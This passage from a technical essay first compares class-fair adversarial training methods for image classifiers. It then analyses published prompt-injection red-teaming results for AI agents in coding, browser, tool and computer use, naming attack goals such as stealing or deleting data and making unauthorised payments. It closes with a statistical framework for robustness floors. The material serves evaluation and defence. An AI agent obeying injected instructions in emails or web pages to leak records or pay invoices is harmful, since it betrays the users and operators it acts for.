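Pethick and colleagues also tested the selection rule without changing the training method. They used ordinary adversarial training and kept the saved version with the best worst-class accuracy on held-out images, instead of the best average. Worst-class robust accuracy on the test set rose from 23.5% to 28.6%, and the average fell from 51.4% to 49.1%. Under the same rule, CFOL did better on both, with a worst-class accuracy of 32.6% and an average of 49.4%.

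Newer methods take more account of which classes lose accuracy. Lee and colleagues reduce the weight and training budget of the classes most similar to a weak class, since those cause most of its errors. They report much better results on the worst class with no loss of average robust accuracy. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several other methods, including one that penalises differences in robust error between classes.

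*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) tested the CODAT method with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. Against a 100-step projected gradient descent attack, CODAT greatly improved accuracy on cats and deer but slightly reduced it on some stronger classes. It also had the lowest variance between classes of all the methods tested, but low variance alone can be misleading. In Li and Liu's tests, the method with the lowest variance had the lowest average accuracy, and lower accuracy on its worst class than WAT.

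### The cost to the average

The table compares several methods with ordinary adversarial training. Each arrow goes from the ordinary method's robust accuracy to the new method's, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last three rows are from Li and Liu's tests, which used TRADES as the ordinary method. "Cost-sensitive learning" is Li and Liu's name for Benz and colleagues' approach.

| Method and dataset | Attack | Average | Worst class |
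|---|---|---|---|
| CFOL, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 46.4% → 44.4% | 12.6% → 20.7% |
| CFOL, CIFAR-100 | Projected gradient descent | 28.2% → 25.2% | 0% → 4% |
| CFOL, STL10 | Projected gradient descent | 36.9% → 37.6% | 5.9% → 12.3% |
| WAT, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 48.6% → 46.0% | 21.7% → 30.1% |
| Fair Robust Learning, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 48.6% → 45.9% | 21.7% → 26.1% |
| Cost-sensitive learning, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 48.6% → 40.3% | 21.7% → 29.2% |

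The average fell in every case except STL10, where it rose by 0.7 points, which is within sampling error. In theory, if a model already has the highest possible average, improving its worst class can't raise that average. Training doesn't produce such a model in practice, so the worst class and the average can sometimes both improve.

A method may also appear to improve both average and worst-class robust accuracy because the baseline is weak. Xu and colleagues' combined method had an average robust accuracy of 47.3% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 30.5%, compared with 43.6% and 17.3% for basic adversarial training. But TRADES, at its more robust setting, had 50.7% and 22.4%, so the combined method did better than TRADES on the worst class but 3.4 points worse on average.

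The first improvements to a weak class often raise the average error only slightly. In the example with a narrow and a wide class, moving the threshold from 0.24 to 0 cuts the wide class's error under attack from 35.2% to 30.9% and raises the average error by only 0.4 points. Moving it further to −0.33, where both classes have an error of 25.2%, raises the average by another 1.9 points. Li and Liu's results with different values of η, which controls how strongly WAT favours weak classes, mostly follow the same pattern under AutoAttack.

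| η | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, without WAT | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| 0.01 | 47.7% | 22.6% |
| 0.05 | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| 0.1 | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 31.1% |

Increasing the setting from 0.01 to 0.05 raised worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.5 raised worst-class accuracy by 1 point and lowered the average by about 2. Each setting has only one result, so the exact trade-off rates are uncertain.

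Li and Liu's score is the relative rise in worst-class accuracy minus the relative fall in average accuracy. A tiny gain can therefore score highly if the worst class starts very low. On CIFAR-100, one method scored 0.900 by raising worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, which is one more correct image out of the 100 test images in the class. WAT scored 0.334 on CIFAR-10 for a much larger gain.

Whether CFOL is worth using depends on how much more harmful an error on the weak class is than an error on another class. On CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent, CFOL raised accuracy on the original worst class by at least 8.5 points and lowered average accuracy across the ten classes by 1.24 points. If the gain was 8.5 points, the other nine classes lost about 21 points in total. CFOL is then worthwhile if an error on the weak class is at least about 2.5 times as harmful as an error on another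 class.

That calculation assumes that the weakest class is the one that matters. On CIFAR-10 that class is usually cats, and an operator may care far more about another class whose robustness these methods reduce. The operator can give that other class a higher weight, but has to check its robust accuracy directly, because worst-class accuracy can improve when the operator's chosen class does not.

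## Attack results by setting for AI agents

An AI agent's inputs divide naturally into slices by setting. The same model may write code, call other software, browse the web or operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. The places where an attacker can hide a prompt injection, and the damage it can do, differ between these settings.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports results for all four settings. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. The table shows how often attackers succeeded when the model had no added safeguards and used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting.

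| Setting | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate at that many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, an automated attacker | 200 | 0% |
| Browser use | Anthropic's own automated attacker | 10 | 2.06% |
| Tool use | Fixed set of attacks written by people | 100 | 21.7% |
| Computer use | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 78.6% |

On a single attempt, Shade succeeded 0% of the time in coding and 17.8% of the time in computer use. Anthropic also tested classifiers that look for injected instructions and warn the model. In computer use, these classifiers lowered the success rate from 17.8% to 9.7% on one attempt and from 78.6% to 57.1% over 200 attempts. They therefore cut the success rate by nearly half for a single attempt, but by only about a quarter for an attacker who could keep trying.

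### Scenarios and attempts

For browser use, Anthropic reports two success rates for the same test. The attacker wrote 10 injections for each of 389 scenarios, for up to 3,890 attempts. At least one injection worked in eight scenarios (2.06%), and about 11 attempts worked overall (0.29%). The per-attempt rate excludes injections that a model never saw because it didn't reach the page containing them.

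The rate per attempt estimates how often one planted injection works when an agent reads it. The rate per scenario estimates how often an attacker with ten different injections gets at least one to work. The scenario rate can't be lower than the attempt rate if every injection reaches the model. The last column of the table uses the k-attempt formula to calculate the scenario rate that would result if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

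| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios expected if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 2.06% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 18.77% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | 54.24% | 90% |

Successful attacks on the two older models occurred in far fewer scenarios than they would have if all scenarios were equally difficult. Opus 4.5 failed in 73 scenarios, on average more than three times in each, and withstood all ten injections in the other 316. An operator whose work resembles those 73 scenarios faces a much higher risk per attempt than the average of 6.40%.

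### Goals that survive 200 attempts

The computer-use results also suggest that some goals are harder to achieve than others. If every independent try had a 17.8% chance of success, whatever the goal, an attacker would achieve 98% of goals within 20 tries and practically all within 200. Shade achieved only 78.6%. The published percentages fit a set of 14 goals, the number in later cards, so Shade achieved 11 and failed on three.

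If each independent try had a 1.5% chance of achieving a goal, all 200 tries would fail only about 5% of the time. The three goals for which every try failed were therefore probably at least ten times harder than the average goal. Part of the difference may instead arise because Shade revises its attacks as it goes, while the formula assumes independent attempts.

### A stronger attacker with the same number of attempts

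Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had already reached a 0% attack success rate on an earlier version of the computer-use test, so Gray Swan, the security company that makes Shade, supplied a stronger attacker. Anthropic published results for both versions of the attacker. The table gives the share of goals each achieved within 200 attempts, without added safeguards.

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
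|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, without extended thinking | 7.14% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.5, without extended thinking | 28.6% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | 0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, with extended thinking | 0% | 78.6% |

Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the stronger attacker succeeded on 20.0% of first attempts, nearly three times the original attacker's success rate after 200 attempts. Reporting only the number of attempts therefore omits most of what determines the result. The difference between models also depended on the attacker. The original attacker achieved one goal out of 14 against Opus 4.6 and four against Opus 4.5, while the stronger one achieved 12 against each. On single attempts, the stronger attacker still succeeded less often against Opus 4.6 (20.0%) than against Opus 4.5 (35.4%).

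Anthropic argues that real attackers would probably do worse, because Gray Swan optimised the stronger version against Claude and used simplified scenarios in which the model can always find the injection. That is a fair reason not to read 85.7% as a forecast, but the 0% was no better, because it came from an attacker that had become too weak to test the models.

### Static and adaptive attackers

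The tool-use results come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, a static test that Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. A static test uses a fixed collection of attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to what the model does. Thousands of people competed to find attacks that worked on AI agents, and Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked on several models. These attacks are meant to make an agent leak confidential information, pursue a competing objective, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action, such as making an unauthorised payment.

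Static tests make models easy to compare because every model faces the same attacks. But Anthropic warns that a model can learn to resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. A low attack success rate on a static test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate against an attacker who studied the model.

In the ART benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. This was surprising because earlier Claude models had shown the opposite. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so the gap is little more than one scenario, and Anthropic found no such effect in its other injection tests. Anthropic could not examine the failures because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret. The result is a reason to test both modes, but it is too weak to show that extended thinking makes the model easier to attack.

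### Why the four settings have no meaningful average

The weighted average of slices described earlier requires every slice to face the same attack budget, but the four settings in the Opus 4.6 card had different attackers, numbers of attempts and kinds of scenario. An average of their success rates therefore doesn't describe the risk from any real attacker. Weighting the settings equally gives about 26%. Weighting them by number of scenarios gives about 5%, assuming 40 coding scenarios as in later cards, because most of the scenarios are browser use.

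The same problem affects comparisons between settings. Gray Swan had strengthened the attacker for computer use, but not for coding, before the February results in which computer use looks far more dangerous. Under the original attacker, with extended thinking, the attack success rate for computer use had also been 0%.

A fairer comparison would give each setting an equally strong attacker and the same number of attempts. Equal strength is hard to define for attacks as different as a hidden comment in a code file and a fake button on a screen. An evaluator can at least build the attacks for every setting in the same way and report the results for each setting separately.

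### One benchmark across three settings

The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark comes closer to this. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) used it in place of ART because recent Claude models had become too robust for ART results to distinguish them. Gray Swan built IPI with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Its first version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use. All the attacks aim to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting or stealing data.

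Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% within 15, so a single attempt on it succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, used an enlarged version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 had success rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. This time the card also broke down the 15-attempt result by setting:

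| Setting | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Computer use | 4.1% |
| Coding | 0.3% |
| Tool use | 0.0% |
| All scenarios | 1.0% |

The aggregate is a quarter of the 4.1% rate for computer use. If each scenario counts equally, the figures imply that computer use makes up roughly a fifth of the benchmark. If it made up half, the same model's aggregate would be about 2%. An operator who lets the model control a screen should therefore use the computer-use rate rather than the aggregate. The mix of settings also varies between models. Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8 on computer use, so that model's aggregate leaves out the setting in which Fable 5.1 was weakest.

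Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% on the July version and 4.8% on the September version. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same scenarios, but only half lower than Opus 5's July rate.

Comparisons between developers need similar care. Attacks written against a particular model tend to work best on that model, so models the contestants targeted look worse than those they didn't. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable, and by September it had stopped reporting results for models that recent contestants had attacked. It also notes that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, while the Claude models had no protection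 designed specifically against injection.

### Coding under a stronger attacker

In September, Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for coding, for longer and on more varied attacks, as had been done for computer use in February. The old and new versions each made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken at least once. All models used extended thinking. Probes are safeguards that inspect outside material before the model acts on it.

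| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less robust against the stronger one. A stronger attacker can therefore reverse the ranking of agents, just as a change in ε can reverse the ranking of image classifiers.

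The probes also look more effective when measured per attempt than per scenario. For Opus 5, they stopped about four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. The lower rate per attempt is valuable if an operator can detect an attacker after a few failures, but without monitoring the attacker still succeeds.

Computer use had looked by far the worst setting in February, but its attack success rates were now very low. Across 2,800 attempts on 14 scenarios, Shade succeeded five times against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore did better per attempt but worse per scenario, although Anthropic rightly treats the difference in successful attempts as noise. February's contrast between coding and computer use had reversed, which is further evidence that the contrast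 depended on the attackers.

These tests are also less adaptive than they may sound. For coding, Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against previous Claude models on the same 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged against the new models. Knowing the scenarios in advance helps the attacker, as Anthropic points out, but training against older models puts it at a disadvantage, since a new model may have weaknesses it never learned to exploit. A low attack success rate could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker is out of date. Opus 5's jump from 2.68% to 90.93% suggests that the attacker's age explained much of the earlier result.

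### When another model answers

Some of the September results measure two models at once. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic included these fallbacks in its injection tests for the first time so that the results would match what users experience.

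In the coding test with the stronger attacker, classifiers diverted about 64% of requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so every success came through Opus 4.8's answers. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 alone would have withstood every attack, because the most dangerous injections may be the ones that trigger the classifiers. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the diverted attacks on Fable 5.1 with the fallback turned off.

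Fallbacks probably also explain why Opus 5's results changed between the July and September cards. In July, the earlier Shade attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking. In September it succeeded in 27, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Against Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, it succeeded in seven scenarios in both cards. The fallbacks, meant to protect against a different kind of misuse, had apparently made the product easier to attack. On the IPI benchmark, however, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally often whichever model answered.

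Gray Swan discovered that other figures were wrong because a default setting had changed, allowing thinking in Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking". In the corrected computer-use test without thinking, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of attempts and in four scenarios, up from 0.39% and one scenario in July. Anyone setting a requirement from published results should check whether a later card has revised them.

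The browser test shows how much the full product's robustness can differ from the model's. In September, Anthropic tested 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, across 10 scenarios. With auto mode, which adds probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded. However, professional attackers had developed these injections against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not revise them for Fable 5.1 in auto mode, so the result gives less assurance about an attacker who has studied auto mode.

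The browser scenarios also changed. The July and September tests concentrated on high-quality attacks and used only scenarios in which the model always encountered the attack. Opus 5 failed in 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%) in July, compared with 2.06% for Opus 4.6 in February. The harder test could account for the whole increase, so the two figures do not show that the newer model is worse.

### What the developers break out

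OpenAI's most prominent recent figures separate attacks by source. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the company reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection, in which the user supplies the malicious instructions, and 97.13% robust against indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside material. The split is useful because agents constantly read outside material, and Cross argues that the indirect figure matters most for them. Anthropic's injection results cover only indirect injection.

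A robustness of 97.13% corresponds to an attack success rate of 2.87%, but its meaning depends on the attacker and the number of attempts. On the IPI benchmark, attacks on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt, a robustness of 96.9%, but robustness fell to 80.0% within 15 attempts. GPT-6 Sol's single percentage doesn't show whether it does better or worse under repeated attack. Dividing results into direct and indirect injection also doesn't show whether coding or computer use is the weaker setting.

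Gray Swan's benchmark also covers Google's models. In the September results, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from outside Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, while most others were between 24% and 53%. The Google figures come from a competitor's system card, although an outside company ran the test. They compare models at a stated number of attempts, but Gemini's single rate across all scenarios does not show which settings account for the failures.

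Anthropic's cards provide the most detail, with separate results for coding, tool use, computer use and browser use, and rates both per attempt and per scenario. February's card gave figures for 1 and 200 attempts by Shade. The later cards instead give the success rate over all attempts and the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. Readers can still see how often attacks succeed with 1 attempt and with 200, but not how the rate changes in between. Reporting which attempt first succeeded in each scenario would show this.

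Fable 5.1's rates should not stand in for those of its successor, Fable 5.2, because they depended so much on fallbacks and on the attacker's age. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the new model on November 9, and Mowshowitz's review of its system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on prompt injection.

### A conversation that lasts several turns

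Settings matter in ordinary conversation too. Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 handles suicide and self-harm, first in single messages and then in longer conversations. In the longer conversations, another Claude model played the user, following instructions written by experts.

| Test | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn, harmless responses | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 100% |
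| Several turns, appropriate responses throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The drop from 99.30% to 60% does not measure the effect of conversation length alone, because the two rows use different standards. A single response counts as harmless if it does not facilitate harm, while a conversation counts as appropriate only if the model behaves well throughout, judged against criteria written for that subject. For example, Anthropic counts it as an improvement that the model less often suggests holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm. That suggestion need not facilitate self-harm, but Anthropic considers such methods clinically contested and says research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm.

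Small risks adding up over a conversation are unlikely to explain the drop either. If each response had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, it would take about 73 responses for the chance of a conversation with no failures to fall to 60%. The stricter criteria and the way the simulated user develops the conversation probably both contribute.

The right-hand column adds the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. This is a set of standing instructions, including safety guidance, that the model receives before the conversation. It raised the rate of appropriate conversations by 34 points, well beyond the margins of error. A company that builds a counselling or companionship service directly on the model, without such instructions, should plan around the 60% rate measured without them. It would get almost no warning from the single-turn harmless rates without a system prompt,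 which averaged 94.67% across all 16 policy areas and were higher than that for suicide and self-harm.

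## Setting and testing a floor for each critical slice

A company that builds a counselling service on a language model has to decide what rate of appropriate conversations is good enough, and it should decide before it sees the results. A floor records that decision in a form that somebody else can test. It has five items:

1. The slice, defined clearly enough that two people would sort the same inputs into it.
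2. The attack budget, such as an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 or 200 attempts.
3. The attack, with the computing power that goes into preparing and running it.
4. The minimum score, which is robust accuracy for a classifier and the share of goals the attacker fails to achieve for a language model or agent.
5. The confidence level, which limits the chance that a model below the minimum passes by luck.

A model passes only if it meets the floor on every slice, so a surplus on one slice can't offset a shortfall on another. If a floor leaves out any detail of the attack, such as the number of attempts or what the attacker knows about the model, two evaluators can test the same floor and reach opposite verdicts. For example, a model might be "95% robust against false invoices" when the attacker makes one attempt from an old list of prompts, but fail badly when an attacker who has studied the model makes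 200 attempts.

### Choosing the minimum and the budget

A slice's minimum score depends on how much harm a failure does and how often attackers will try. If an operator expects N attack campaigns a year against the slice and can tolerate T successful ones, the failure rate must be no higher than T/N. With 20 campaigns a year and one tolerable success every five years, T is 0.2 and the limit is 0.2/20, or 1%, so the minimum score is 99%. Both N and T are guesses, and attackers may come back more often once something has worked, so a high estimate of N is safer.

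The budget depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A thief who could make $2,000 from one success and spends $10 on each attempt has no reason to plan for more than 200 attempts. This reasoning fails for attackers who want to do harm for its own sake or who can reuse one attack on many victims, so the operator has to estimate their resources instead.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, also measures how much money an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Almost anyone can afford $300, so a floor for harms this severe needs a much larger attack budget.

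*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These ratings could help an operator choose slices and budgets, but they don't measure how well a model withstands the attacks.

A floor at the largest plausible budget covers every smaller one. A robustness curve never rises as the budget grows, so a slice with a true score of at least 99% at 200 attempts also scores at least 99% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. This holds only for the same kind of attack. A floor for ℓ∞ changes gives little protection against ℓ1 changes. An operator needs another floor at a smaller budget only if it requires a higher score there. For example, it might require 99.9% on the first attempt because far more people will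 try once than 200 times.

Evaluators should still publish the curve beyond the floor's budget. Two models may both score 99% at 200 attempts, while at 400 attempts one scores 98% and the other 60%. The budget is an estimate, so the model that still scores 98% is the safer choice. Results at higher budgets can also show that a developer trained a model to withstand the stated budget and little more.

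### A specification with three slices

Consider an office assistant, an AI agent that reads a company's incoming email and can act on it. Attackers can hide prompt injections in those emails. The company defines three slices by what the attacker wants the agent to do.

| Slice | Attack budget | Attack and compute | Minimum score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose customer records | 200 emails | Adaptive attacker, trained on the finished product for 500 GPU-hours | 99% | 95% |
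| Pay a false invoice | 50 emails | Same attacker | 95% | 95% |
| Cancel or move appointments | 10 emails | Same attacker | 90% | 95% |

The company can't take back leaked records and thinks a thief could sell them for $2,000, so it uses the budget and minimum calculated above. For invoices, the agent can't pay more than $500 without a person's approval, so at $10 an email the budget is 50 emails. The company expects 40 invoice campaigns a year and can absorb two losses, or 5%. Tampering with appointments earns an attacker very little, and staff can easily undo it. The company expects ten of these campaigns a year and tolerates one success.

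Each test scenario combines a task for the agent with a goal for the attacker. The agent fails the scenario if the attacker achieves the goal at least once within the budget.

An assistant that ignored every email would pass all three floors, so the company also requires its assistant to complete at least 95% of ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it.

### How many tests a floor needs

If a model fails at rate q on a slice, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

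upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for adverse events in small medical trials. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in drug trials. In that case, n is the number of people in the subgroup.

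| Tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show a failure rate of at most 1%, an evaluator therefore needs 299 tests without a single failure.

Anthropic's February results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that a 0% rate can prove little. Anthropic does not state how many coding goals it used, but 40 is the smallest number that fits the results, because every 200-attempt coding rate is a multiple of 2.5%, including 7.5% (3/40) and 17.5% (7/40). This is an inference, and 80 would fit equally well, but 40 matches the count in later cards, as does the 14 inferred for computer use.

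Attackers had no successes on 40 coding goals, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 7%. In the browser test, they succeeded in 8 of 389 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 3.7%. Considering only sampling error, the browser result is better evidence of a low attack success rate.

The sample size in the formula is the number of scenarios, not attempts. Two hundred attempts at each of 14 goals make 2,800 attempts but cover only 14 goals. If none succeeded, the formula would give a bound of 0.1% when applied to the attempts and 19% when applied to the goals. Only the 19% bound applies to a new goal, and it assumes that the test goals are a random sample of what attackers would try. In practice, designers usually write or select the goals.

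A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would pass a 299-test plan only 74% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures rejects fewer of them. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for 95% confidence.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
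|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

With 628 scenarios and two failures allowed, the same model would pass 97% of the time.

Suppose the company chooses the plans in the last column for its office assistant and gets these results.

| Slice | Failures | Observed score | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
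| Customer records | 1 of 628 | 99.8% | 0.75% | 1% | Pass |
| False invoices | 4 of 124 | 96.8% | 7.2% | 5% | Fail |
| Appointments | 2 of 61 | 96.7% | Just under 10% | 10% | Pass |

The agent withstood the attacker in 99.1% of all 813 scenarios but fails the specification. Its observed score on invoices is above the 95% minimum, but an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would do at least this well about a quarter of the time, so the company can't rule out a 5% failure rate at the confidence level it chose.

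It could keep the product and require a person to approve every payment while the agent handles the rest, or it could improve the agent and test it again on new scenarios. A larger test might also have had a different result. If the true failure rate on invoices is 3%, the agent meets the floor but had only a 28% chance of passing with 124 scenarios. A test with 1,000 scenarios could allow 38 failures, and the agent would pass about 94% of the time.

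Customer records, the strictest slice, need up to 125,600 attempts (628 × 200), compared with 6,200 for invoices and 610 for appointments.

The same principle applies to image classifiers under attack, where failures are common and a realistic floor is often far below 99%. To show with 95% confidence that its robust accuracy is above 60%, a classifier must get about 626 of 1,000 attacked images right, or 69 of 100. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a classifier must score nine points above a 60% floor to pass on any one class.

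### Requiring every slice to pass

The company ran three tests, each with up to a 5% chance of passing an inadequate slice. The chance of wrongly passing the agent is still at most 5%. An inadequate agent is below the minimum on at least one slice. It can pass only if it passes the test on that slice, which happens at most 5% of the time whatever the other results are.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests* (Dobson and Murphy, 2022) contrasts it with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests, so five outlier tests with an overall error of 5% would each get 1%.

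In its guidance, the US drug regulator, the FDA, takes the same view of trials in which a drug must work on each of several measures. These trials need no correction, but effective drugs fail them more often. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent measures, it has a 64% chance of success on both. The FDA recommends a larger trial, with about a 90% chance of success on each.

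It also rejects loosening the individual tests to compensate, even though a drug with no effect on either measure would rarely pass both by luck. A drug that works on only one measure needs just one lucky result to pass, and looser tests make that result more likely. An agent that is excellent on two slices and inadequate on the third also needs just one lucky result.

Under the office assistant's plans, an agent whose true failure rate on every slice is a fifth of the limit would pass each test about 87% of the time. If the results are independent, it would pass all three only 66% of the time, and ten such tests about 25% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing ten, it would need about a 98% chance of passing each. Every added slice therefore requires more testing or leads to more good models being rejected, which is a reason to set floors only where failure is serious.

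A search for weak slices needs a correction for multiple testing, because a single bad result counts as a finding. With 100 slices that all meet the floor, testing each at the 0.05% level instead of 5% lowers the chance of any false alarm from 99% to about 5%. The stricter level also makes real weaknesses harder to detect, so retesting suspicious slices on new inputs is often better.

Repeated submissions also need a correction. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model that are all just below the floor on one slice and far above it on the others. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The FDA asks drug companies to specify all measures and analyses in advance, and not to change the plan after learning which patients received the drug. An evaluator should likewise fix the slices, sample sizes and number of permitted retests before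 the attacks begin, and require higher confidence if there will be several tries.

### Weak attacks

The upper bounds cover only sampling error. They apply to the same attack on more scenarios of the same kind, and a better attack can easily exceed them. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6 withstood the original computer-use attacker on every goal, which gives an upper bound of 19% on the attack success rate if there were 14 goals. The stronger attacker then achieved a success rate of 78.6%. Running the original attacker on 1,000 more goals would have tightened the bound without revealing the weakness.

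Medicine has a similar problem with side effects that nobody recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough a study's detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. A sample-size formula can't account for thoroughness.

Before testing a new model, an evaluator can run the attack on a model with a known weakness. If the attack doesn't find that weakness, a good score on the new model is weak evidence of robustness. The result should include a date, because a model that passes now may fail against a better attack later, and the operator should repeat the test when one appears.

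For image classifiers, certified accuracy avoids the problem but may not settle whether the floor is met. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 60% survived the attack and a verifier certified 45%. The classifier therefore meets a 40% floor on those images and misses a 65% floor, but it could meet or miss a 50% floor. The specification should state whether the developer has to prove robustness or the evaluator has to find an attack. For the most serious harms, it makes sense to require proof from the developer.

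### Car safety ratings

Car safety ratings already use floors. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores each car in four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Under its "worst score principle", a car needs at least 80% in every stage for five stars, 70% for four, and so on down to 40% for one.

It also calculates a weighted average, but only to choose the best cars of the year. A car with 90% in the first three stages and 62% in post-crash safety would have a weighted average of 87.2% and get three stars.

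Further minimums apply within a stage. A car can't get five stars if any of the listed body regions, such as the driver's head and neck, is rated red in the crash tests, however high its total score. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* calls these rules backstops. They prevent good leg protection, for example, from making up for a dangerous blow to the head.

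Euro NCAP does allow limited compensation among the first three stages, where up to 5 surplus points can move to an adjacent stage. A car with 84% in crash avoidance and 76% in crash protection could still get five stars. Euro NCAP justifies this partly on the grounds that technology in adjacent stages can address similar crashes. That reasoning would not apply to slices where different people are harmed, since better protection for one patient group does not protect another.

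Euro NCAP also checks for safety features that get in the driver's way. It monitors problems such as false alarms on the road and can withhold a rating from a car that drivers would find unacceptable. This check resembles the requirement that the office assistant complete ordinary tasks.

Euro NCAP is a precedent for the pass rule, but not for measuring robustness to attacks. Its crash tests don't involve an opponent who looks for the angle at which a particular car fails, and its star thresholds have no confidence level.

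### The EU AI Act

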